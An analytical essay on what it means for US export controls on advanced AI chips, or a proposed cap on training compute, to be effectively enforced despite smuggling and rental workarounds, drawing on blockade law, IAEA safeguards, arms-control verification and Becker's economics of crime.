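# When a restriction on AI chips or training compute is effectively enforced although some evade it

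## The restrictions and who enforces them

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to China. Later rules extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, to Chinese-owned companies abroad and, in November 2026, to many data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Some researchers have proposed a different restriction, a training-compute limit, which would cap the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model.

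People can evade restrictions on AI chips or training compute, and smugglers already evade the chip rules. People break most laws to some extent, so smuggling alone does not show that the United States has failed to enforce its controls. As a first working definition, a restriction is effectively enforced when the risk of detection and punishment is high enough to keep evasion below the level that would defeat its purpose. Applying this definition requires knowing what the rules forbid, which has changed several times.

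### Why governments control chips

Training an AI model takes a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, which developers run on thousands of specialised chips at once, usually for weeks or months. Meta, for example, reported training its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Single H100s have commonly sold for $25,000 or more, so the chips for such a project cost roughly $400 million, not including buildings or electricity.

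Very few companies can make these chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, names six leading producers of advanced semiconductors, four American and two South Korean. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from idling. In 2023, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron held essentially the whole market for this memory. Nvidia designs its chips but does not fabricate them. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

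A government that can regulate a few companies can affect nearly the whole supply of AI chips. It could not restrict algorithms this way, because anyone can copy them for free. But chips are small, expensive and scarce, which also makes them worth smuggling.

### The US rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the chip rules. It issued the first on 7 October 2022. That rule restricted a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is BIS's measure of processing power. It equals the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

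Nvidia responded by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with connection speeds below the limit. They were legal and still good for training. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route. According to CSIS, BIS dropped the connection-speed test, restricted chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough performance into a small area, and extended licensing to 43 more countries to block resale through third parties. BIS also began requiring a licence for exports to any company that was headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company itself was located. BIS officials said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controlled items and put 140 more companies on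 its blacklist, the Entity List.

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limit. In April 2025 the company disclosed in a securities filing that the government had told it the H20 would also need a licence for export to China. Lobbying by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang helped to reverse this restriction, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

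The Trump administration caused more legal trouble with another reversal in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The Biden administration had issued the rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in its last days. The Trump administration then published no replacement for eighteen months. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the resulting doubt about which parts of the old guidance still applied.

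In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. The chips travel from Taiwan through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allows the US government to charge a 25 percent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy. They doubt that anyone can audit compliance once the chips are in China.

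BIS later licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000. Far fewer chips than BIS licensed seem to have reached their buyers, because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to favour domestic processors. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

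The abandoned Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for some chips from one section of the regulations to another. When the government stopped enforcing the new section, compliance staff began to ask whether the requirement had lapsed. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that sales to such subsidiaries still required one. It maintained that the ultimate-parent test had applied without interruption since November 2023, and that companies that had made these sales without a licence had broken the law. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had been real. The disagreement makes evasion harder to count, because the same shipments could be either smuggling in effect or ordinary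 trade.

The latest large change took effect on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three changes that matter for enforcement:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.
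- Exporters need a licence for any advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the redirection of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country for which no licence exists. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.
- The Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

Holland & Knight's 1 December summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that require a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. At the end of 2026, therefore, nobody can say how the rule works in practice.

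### From the factory to the user

A typical chip changes hands several times. TSMC fabricates it for Nvidia. Nvidia sells it, usually mounted on a board with others, to a server builder, which assembles complete machines with processors, memory and cooling. The server builder sells the machines either directly to a large cloud company or to a distributor. The distributor may sell them to a reseller, which sells them to the company that will run them. That company may rent the machines to customers who run their models on the chips without owning them, and who may be on another continent.

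Each seller in this chain knows its own customer but knows less and less about buyers further along. US law tries to make up for this by attaching duties to the chip as well as to the first sale. A licence can be required for the original export, for a reexport from one foreign country to another, and for a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country. The foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, brings chips made in Taiwan under US law. Under the November 2026 rule, a change of use can count as a transfer, so a data centre in Thailand that switches from local customers to a large Chinese one needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the machines. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes another far-reaching provision, under which BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a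 violation if a foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information to show that it complies.

A single intermediary, the Singapore company Megaspeed, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the sum from a Bloomberg review of trade records. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor has charged it.

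### Who does what

BIS drafts the rules, decides on licence applications, investigates suspected breaches with its own agents, and can impose fines or bar a company from receiving US exports. It also sends officials to make end-use checks, which are visits before or after shipment to confirm who has an item and what it is used for, but it has few people for this work.

A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides which companies go on the Entity List, rather than BIS alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A listed company needs a licence for everything covered by US export rules, and BIS refuses applications by default. In November 2026 the committee added Megaspeed and six other firms because of a significant risk of diversion, without finding that any diversion had happened.

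Specialists immediately disagreed about how much effect the listing would have. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out the special designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This seems the better reading, and it would mean that the omission matters only for weaker chips.

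Other departments can also overrule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in practice. BIS states in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers read this unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government.

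The Department of Justice prosecutes criminal violations. BIS can hold a company liable for an unlicensed export made by mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and only federal prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. In the Megaspeed case, the committee listed the company while the Justice Department was pursuing a criminal investigation that had produced no charge.

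American agents have no police powers in Johor or Singapore, so they depend on the local government for searches, seizures and arrests. That government enforces its own law and has its own interests, including the investment that data centres bring. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry promised to tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the trade minister had said earlier that month that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States can press reluctant governments, and the November rule mentions import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

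### Evasion and lawful avoidance

Evasion means getting around a restriction by breaking the law. A reseller evades the controls if it tells a distributor that a rack of servers will stay in Malaysia, then ships it to Shenzhen under an invoice for ordinary computer parts. CSIS mentions investigative reports of similar smuggling operations, with some orders above $100 million and goods that included whole servers.

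Lawful avoidance means getting the restricted benefit in a way the rule does not forbid, mainly by renting. From 2023 a company in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of several Southeast Asian countries among the world's top importers of AI chips. The companies had good grounds for thinking the practice legal, as BIS had advised that the export regulations did not cover services supplying computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

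Smuggling and legal rental call for different remedies. More inspectors and heavier fines can reduce smuggling, but they don't stop a Chinese firm from renting chips legally. Such rentals result from a gap in the law, so they aren't evidence of lax enforcement. The firm still gets to train its model, however, so even a perfectly enforced restriction can fail to deny anyone the use of chips.

In November 2026 BIS made this distinction less clear. It now maintains that an existing rule already required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips or was the only or main remote user of a data centre's capacity (more than half of the total), and it has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The National Law Review article treats this as a retroactive ban. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has authority over remote access at all, since the agency had itself urged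 Congress to pass a bill granting that power and Congress has not done so. Until a court decides, some of the rentals from 2023 to 2026 cannot be placed in either category with certainty.

Renting below the new threshold remains lawful. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100 chips, at one data centre or across several that are linked and share their work.

### Measuring compute

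Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,370, so a thousand H20s are about 150 H100-equivalents. (The figure of about 750 above comes from dividing 12 million by 15,800.) The conversion is rough. An H200, for example, counts as one H100 because it has the same peak arithmetic rate, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many tasks.

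H100-equivalents measure capacity. Training compute measures what a developer has done with it: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into one model. For the usual type of language model a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

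Several laws use this quantity as a compute threshold, an amount above which a developer has legal duties but may continue training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds only the European threshold.

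A training-compute limit would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain number of operations. The operations would be counted in the same way as for reporting to the European Commission, but developers would have a much stronger incentive to cheat. Concealing a training run from the Commission spares a developer some paperwork and scrutiny, whereas concealing a run above the limit would give it a model that its law-abiding competitors cannot have.

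The chip rules restrict computing capacity, but how much training a developer can do also depends on how long the chips run. At 40 percent of peak speed, which is near what Meta reported, 750 H100s need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. Performing 10²⁶ in a hundred days would take about 29,000 H100s.

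## What it means for a restriction to be effectively enforced

Someone who says the chip controls work may be making any of three claims. The first is that BIS has published the controls and they are in force. The second is that violating them is risky, because the authorities have a real chance of catching and punishing evaders. The third and strongest is that the controls achieve their purpose, for instance by slowing Chinese military AI.

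One of these claims can be true when another is false. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so the rule existed but nobody risked a penalty for breaking it. Breaking the ban on selling the best chips to Chinese firms may have been risky in 2024, but those firms could still use the chips by renting them in Malaysia. A restriction's purpose can also be served without enforcement. Beijing's own import policy, rather than American enforcement, has kept some 600,000 licensed H200s in Hong Kong.

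Calling a restriction "effectively enforced" is mostly a claim about risk. But the working definition also includes part of the claim about purpose, since it requires evasion to stay below the level that would defeat the rule's purpose. Judges and arms-control negotiators have long had to decide how much weight to give a rule's purpose. Three of their tests are useful here, and a restriction can pass all three despite some evasion.

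### The blockade test

In wartime a navy may close an enemy port to all shipping and confiscate neutral ships that try to enter or leave. Early in the nineteenth century, governments abused this power by proclaiming blockades of long coasts while sending few warships or none. These were known as paper blockades. Under the Declaration of Paris of 1856, a blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, meaning that it is maintained by "a force sufficient really to prevent access to the coast of the enemy". Read literally, this would mean that a blockade bound nobody if even one ship slipped in at night.

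After the Spanish-American War, the US Supreme Court had to decide in *The Olinde Rodrigues* (1899) whether to read literally the rule that a blockade must really prevent access to the enemy's coast. The United States proclaimed a blockade of San Juan, in Spanish-held Puerto Rico, on 27 June 1898, while the Olinde Rodrigues, a French mail steamer, was crossing the Atlantic on its way there. On 4 July the American cruiser Yosemite chased the steamer, but it reached the cover of the shore batteries first. When it came out the next morning, an officer from the Yosemite boarded it and wrote a warning in its log. The steamer continued to Haiti and came close to San Juan again on its way back on 17 July. The cruiser New Orleans, which had replaced the Yosemite, captured it and sent it to Charleston, where the government asked a court to confiscate it.

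In *The Olinde Rodrigues* (1898), Judge Brawley of the US District Court for the District of South Carolina, who heard the case first, ordered the ship's release. He went through a century of treaties, diplomatic letters and textbooks, and found that the writers nearly always spoke of squadrons, fleets or a line of ships that made the danger obvious. Off San Juan, one cruiser had been posted 15 miles from the fort at the harbour entrance. A single American warship had been on that station since mid-May, so the proclamation of the blockade had added no force, and Brawley inferred that the cruiser had other duties. He also doubted that the blockade could have put pressure on the town, because every other port on the island was open and no troops stopped goods coming overland.

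The government's lawyers argued that the capture proved the blockade effective. Brawley replied that, by the same logic, one escape would prove it ineffective, and this ship had escaped the Yosemite on 4 July. He also imagined four fast Spanish cruisers, each off a different American port. They would surely have captured ships, probably many, but he did not think that would have made their blockades effective. His reasoning is also relevant when people count prosecutions as evidence that a restriction is enforced.

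The Supreme Court agreed that one capture does not settle whether a blockade is effective, but it overruled Brawley on the effectiveness of this one. It held that the question is practical and mostly one of fact, namely whether it was dangerous for ships to try to enter. On the degree of danger, the justices said only that "it is enough if the danger is real and apparent". The law did not fix how many warships a blockade needed. The New Orleans could make 22 knots, its guns had a range of more than six miles, and its searchlights reached ten. San Juan had a single entrance, and the United States had undertaken to close only that port, not the coast.

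The justices reached this view although they had evidence that ships could evade the blockade. An American captain had written that blockade runners with local pilots could easily get in at night by staying close to shore, and that a considerable force was needed to make the blockade "positively effective". The Court replied that it was enough that entry was in fact dangerous. It quoted an English judge, Stephen Lushington, who had said that no force could bar an entrance with absolute certainty, since ships would get through in darkness, fog or high wind.

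The Court's tolerance had limits, because abandoning enforcement had a different legal effect from a temporary gap in it. The Court cited an English ruling that a blockade remains in force when a storm temporarily drives the squadron off, because everyone expects such interruptions. It also cited a case from Martinique, where judges excused neutral ships from the penalty after the warships watching the island's ports were withdrawn, because the withdrawal had led those aboard to believe they could enter without any risk.

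The French company still got its ship back. The steamer had no cargo or passengers for San Juan, and the Court did not find clear and convincing evidence that the master had meant to enter. But the Court refused damages and made the owners pay costs, because the ship had come suspiciously close and the crew had destroyed papers that named San Juan as a destination. Justice McKenna dissented and would have confiscated the ship. So a government can lose its case against a suspect even though the restriction is effective. A suspect can also suffer substantial losses without a conviction, as this company did when it went months without its ship and had to pay for the ship's custody.

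Applying the blockade test to chips is only an analogy. The law of blockade decides when a country at war may seize neutral ships, and it does not cover export licences. A blockade must be effective to bind anyone, whereas an export control binds every seller even if BIS catches none of them. One port with one entrance is also far easier to watch than a trade that runs through distributors in dozens of countries. The test is still useful for judging whether a trader considering evasion faces a real danger, but it does not measure how much gets through. Even if every ship approaching a port were in danger, enough could still arrive to keep the town supplied.

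### The safeguards test

Nuclear inspectors have had to define effective enforcement in numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants, mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its model agreement with those countries is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Inspectors therefore need to know what quantity of material is significant and how soon they must detect its diversion.

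In the early 1980s, the IAEA explained how it had set the amount of diverted material its safeguards should detect and the deadline for detecting it. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a country would need to make one bomb, including material lost in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline depends on how long it would take to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. That would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency checked samples against the plants' accounts, aiming for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

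The agency could not always detect the loss of one significant quantity. Measurements at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases have an uncertainty of about 1 percent, and 1 percent of a large plant's material can be more than a significant quantity. At a few plants that made low-enriched fuel, the agency therefore raised the loss it aimed to detect to as much as five significant quantities. This gave a country a fair chance of taking one without anyone at the plant noticing. The agency denied that this made safeguards ineffective. The country would still have to enrich the uranium further or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to find it.

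A patient government could also take a little nuclear material from each of many plants, always staying below the amount that triggers an alarm. The IAEA thought this unlikely because staff at many plants would have to cooperate, and it believed that no government would accept the inspections needed to rule it out. The same method is much easier with chips. A smuggler needs several buyers with clean records, who may not know of one another, and can gather their chips in one data centre. An exporter that checks only large orders can approve many small orders that it would have refused as a single order.

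What counts as a significant quantity of chips depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Losing 300 chips hardly matters by itself if the aim is to prevent a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, which takes about 29,000 H100s. But 300 may be too many if the aim is to keep advanced chips out of weapons laboratories. The deadline for timely detection is easier to set. Detection would have to come within the months it takes to install the chips and train a model, because seizing the chips afterwards does not take the model away from anyone who has copied it.

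Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". Another IAEA document explains that the agency therefore does not have to find out what a country did with the missing material. BIS moved in a similar direction with its November 2026 presumption against exporters whose foreign customers cannot show that they comply. In both cases, a failure to account for the material or goods is enough to count against the country or the exporter.

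Detection alone deters little. The IAEA wrote that the risk of detection must be perceived by governments to deter them, and that detection might not worry a government that expected no effective sanctions to follow. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council and withdraw its own assistance, but it cannot force anyone to comply. It conceded that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective, and thought the reactions of individual governments would matter more. Inspectors can therefore do everything paragraph 28 asks of them and still fail to deter a violation, because sanctions depend on the Security Council and individual governments.

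### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator of the 1980s, considered verification of a treaty effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. American governments have judged past treaties by a similar standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines "adequate" verification in similar terms, but adds that the parties must be convinced that nobody could cheat significantly without being detected in time.

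Under this test, a treaty can be effectively verified even if one side breaks it in small ways, but it is hard to agree on which violations are small. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although a 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The physicist David Hafemeister regards this as a clear violation that had no military significance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, however, counts such radars among the most serious examples of undeterred and often militarily significant Soviet violations.

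In a 1985 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Allan Krass thought that arguments about verification were very often substitutes for arguments about military doctrine. Officials of the 1960s and 1970s who believed that small changes in the balance between two huge arsenals made no difference were content with "adequate" verification. Their successors, who saw value in even a marginal superiority, demanded "effective" verification. Krass concluded that a verification system could stay workable only if the standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response.

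Two people could agree on every figure about chip smuggling and still disagree about whether the controls are effectively enforced. Someone who believes that a lead of a few months will decide the competition in AI has reason to call one smuggled cluster significant, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy may think it matters little.

Governments may not respond to a violation even when they agree that it occurred and is significant. Edward Ifft, in a paper for the arms-control project Deep Cuts, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), likewise consider enforcement a bigger problem than verification. They argue that even with perfect verification, a government that had decided to break the rule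 would still have to be deterred and defeated. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), enforcement is also difficult in practice because the violator has to see that it loses more than it gains by breaking the rule, but other governments do not know how it weighed the gains and losses in the first place.

### Three conditions and four cases

The three tests suggest three conditions for calling a restriction effectively enforced:

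1. **Real risk.** Somebody who tries to evade the rule has a substantial chance of being found out, and knows it.
2. **Actual consequences.** Evaders who are found out lose something that matters to them, such as their liberty, their money or their access to suppliers.
3. **Tolerable residual evasion.** The evasion that still takes place is too small, or comes to light too early, to give evaders what the rule was supposed to deny them.

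The first two conditions come from the blockade test, in which capturing a ship at sea both detected and punished evasion. Safeguards separate detection from punishment and add a quantity and a deadline, and Nitze's definition ties the quantity to the harm. The best way to judge whether all three conditions are needed is to look at cases that meet some of them but not others.

The Diffusion Rule after May 2025 is a nearly pure example of an unenforced rule, because the government had told sellers they had little to fear from ignoring it. It fails the conditions on risk and consequences, even if many companies kept obeying it out of caution or habit. Such caution would have been reasonable, since in May 2026 BIS declared past unlicensed sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries illegal. An unenforced rule can therefore still carry some risk if the government may later punish today's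 sales, but that vague possibility falls far short of the real and apparent danger that the Supreme Court required.

Perfect compliance is not evidence of effective enforcement when nobody wants to break the rule. Suppose a government caps training at 10³⁰ operations per model. Reaching the cap in a hundred days would take about 290 million H100s, so no developer would come near it. The government could truthfully report perfect compliance, but that record would not show what would happen to a developer who wanted to exceed the cap and could.

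Nuclear safeguards were partly in this position for years. In the early 1980s the IAEA reported that it had found no diversion in twenty years of inspections, but in another publication it admitted that deterrence was relevant in very few cases, if any. Its inspectors had no right to search a country for undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, largely at undeclared sites. The clean record was accurate for the plants they had visited but a poor guide to what a determined government could do elsewhere.

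Suppose that prosecutors convict forty chip smugglers in a year, but just as many chips reach China as the year before. The smugglers faced real risk and real consequences, so the restriction would pass the blockade test. But it would be odd to call it effectively enforced if the chips that got through were enough to defeat it. One possible reason the convictions didn't reduce the flow is that smugglers are easy to replace. The buyer who ordered the chips is beyond the reach of American courts and can hire another reseller. This case is the best argument for keeping residual evasion as a separate condition, because without it a government could meet the standard by punishing couriers.

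The prosecutions may have reduced smuggling even if the flow of chips did not fall. Suppose smugglers moved 40,000 H100s in each of the two years while demand for smuggled chips tripled. Without the prosecutions, they might have moved 120,000 in the second year, so the prosecutions may have prevented two-thirds of that year's smuggling. But 40,000 H100s would still be more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. If the rule was meant to prevent such a run, enforcement was not effective, even though it deterred a lot of smuggling.

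Few prosecutions and little illegal trade may be the best result available, even if the low number of convictions looks bad. While the Yosemite was blockading San Juan, it ran one armed transport aground and warned many neutral ships away, so much of its work was preventing ships from reaching the port. Similarly, a chip distributor that checks its customers carefully prevents crimes, which leaves fewer to prosecute.

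Several less favorable situations produce the same statistics. Smuggling may be extensive but undetected. Buyers may have lost interest, perhaps because their own government wants them to use domestic chips, or they may be lawfully renting the same chips instead of buying them.

The IAEA hoped that the risk of detection would lead any country set on building a bomb to give up secretly diverting nuclear material and choose another route, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. An open withdrawal alerts every other government, so even this change of route would be a partial success for the IAEA. By contrast, a Chinese firm that switches from smuggling chips to renting them gets its computing power without giving governments a similar warning.

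All three conditions seem to be needed, and the cases call for two refinements of the working definition. First, the risk must be enough to restrain people who want to evade the rule, so an absence of known violations is evidence of effective enforcement only where somebody had a reason to try. Second, the tolerable level of evasion must follow from a stated purpose, with a quantity and a deadline, before anybody counts the smuggled chips. Otherwise both defenders and critics of a rule can choose the level afterwards to suit their conclusion. The number of prosecutions is at most an easily misread clue to the risk, and is not part of the definition.

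### Costly, risky and limited

Many specialists would accept roughly this standard. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told the national-security publication The Cipher Brief that no export control regime is completely leakproof. He thinks the aim should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". Here "risky" covers detection and punishment, and "limited in scale" corresponds to a tolerable amount of remaining evasion.

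A restriction can make evasion expensive and difficult even when nobody is punished. A smuggler's customer may pay a premium, wait longer, receive mixed lots and have no manufacturer support when a server fails. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the chip controls are still effective at the present level of smuggling because they make China's AI development much more expensive and the chips much harder to obtain and use. He also said that the United States could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will, mainly by requiring technology that verifies a chip's location.

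His two statements describe a restriction that achieves much of its purpose even though the government could enforce it better. This is coherent, but it makes "effective" a claim about purpose. Cost is also a weak standard. Nobody would call the 25 percent tariff on licensed H200s a ban. If smuggling added 25 percent to the price of a forbidden chip and had no other effect, the ban would work like that tariff, with the money going to smugglers. A buyer with government backing might pay far more than that. Higher costs therefore matter only to the extent that they reduce the number of chips buyers get, so Rasser's formula depends mostly on "limited".

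### Enforced controls that fail anyway

Some critics think the chip controls would fail even if the government succeeded in limiting smuggling. The London think tank Chatham House takes this view in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It accepts that smuggling undermines the controls, but places more weight on the fact that AI progress no longer comes from computing power alone. Developers also improve their models with better algorithms and designs, and with techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and the use of synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models.

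Suppose that better algorithms halve the number of operations needed for a given capability every year. A model that now takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days to train would need about 14,500 for the same period in a year, and about 3,600 in three years. A smuggling trade that delivers a total of 5,000 chips, too few to matter at first, would be enough by the third year. Efficiency gains therefore affect the standard of enforcement as well as the purpose of the rule, because the significant quantity of chips keeps shrinking. The IAEA has no comparable problem with plutonium, because the amount needed for a first bomb does not shrink in this way.

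Rasser replies that developers at the frontier need both efficiency and computing power, and can't substitute one for the other. Sanders argues that reaching any given capability takes less computing power every year, while advancing the frontier takes more. On this account, China would remain a fast follower as long as the United States had far more computing power. American companies can also use better algorithms. If one country has ten times as many chips as another and both double their efficiency, its advantage remains tenfold.

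DeepSeek is also a weaker example than it first appears. According to The Cipher Brief, the company worked with H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. Its good engineers succeeded with chips that the early rule permitted, so their success does not show what they could have done if the rule had been tighter from the start. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

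Which side is right depends largely on what the controls are for. Sanders's answer is a good one if they are meant to preserve an American lead, because efficiency gains do not remove the advantage of having more chips. But Chatham House has the better case if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because the number of chips needed for any fixed capability falls until a modest number is enough, however large the lead is by then.

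Rasser and Sanders both defend a more modest purpose for the controls, which is to delay. Rasser says that the controls gain time and that the question is what the United States does with it. This is reasonable, but it is hard to refute unless someone says how much time, because delaying a capability by three months would count as well as delaying it by three years.

Strict enforcement may work against a restriction's purpose in the long run by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about domestic production had eased. He has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Rasser finds that date credible for older types of component but not for the advanced chips that train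 AI models. Sanders expects China to succeed eventually and considers the controls on chipmaking equipment the most important way to delay it. Neither claims that looser controls would have kept China dependent on American chips, and Rasser calls that hope unrealistic given Beijing's long-standing industrial policy.

Chatham House wants governments to add other layers to export controls rather than abolish them. These could include compute thresholds for training, limits on who may query the most powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. An evader would then have to defeat several restrictions at once. Each new layer would itself need enforcing, and the three conditions would apply to it too.

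Efficiency gains help a smuggler's customer make do with few chips, but under a cap on training compute they help every developer who obeys the law. If the operations needed for a given capability halve every year, then after three years a developer who stays exactly at a cap of 10²⁶ operations can train a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁶. The cap then permits models it was meant to forbid, even though nobody has evaded it. The government could lower the cap to an eighth of its old level. But a developer could then break the new cap in a hundred days with about 3,600 H100s instead of 29,000, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

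## How a risk of detection deters evasion

Whether a given risk of being caught deters smugglers depends on what they stand to gain and lose. If the profit is large enough, they will go ahead despite the risk.

### The expected penalty

The standard model of this choice comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Criminals, on his account, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. For someone who looks only at the average result, evasion pays when

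gain > p × F,

where p is the probability that the authorities catch the evader and make it pay, and F is the size of the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

Suppose a trading company buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million. It gains $50 million before the cost of freight and false papers. If the fine is twice what the servers cost, or $200 million, the expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is 25 percent. The deal is profitable on average only if the chance is lower than that. If the servers instead resell for twice their cost, the gain is $100 million and the break-even chance of detection rises to 50 percent.

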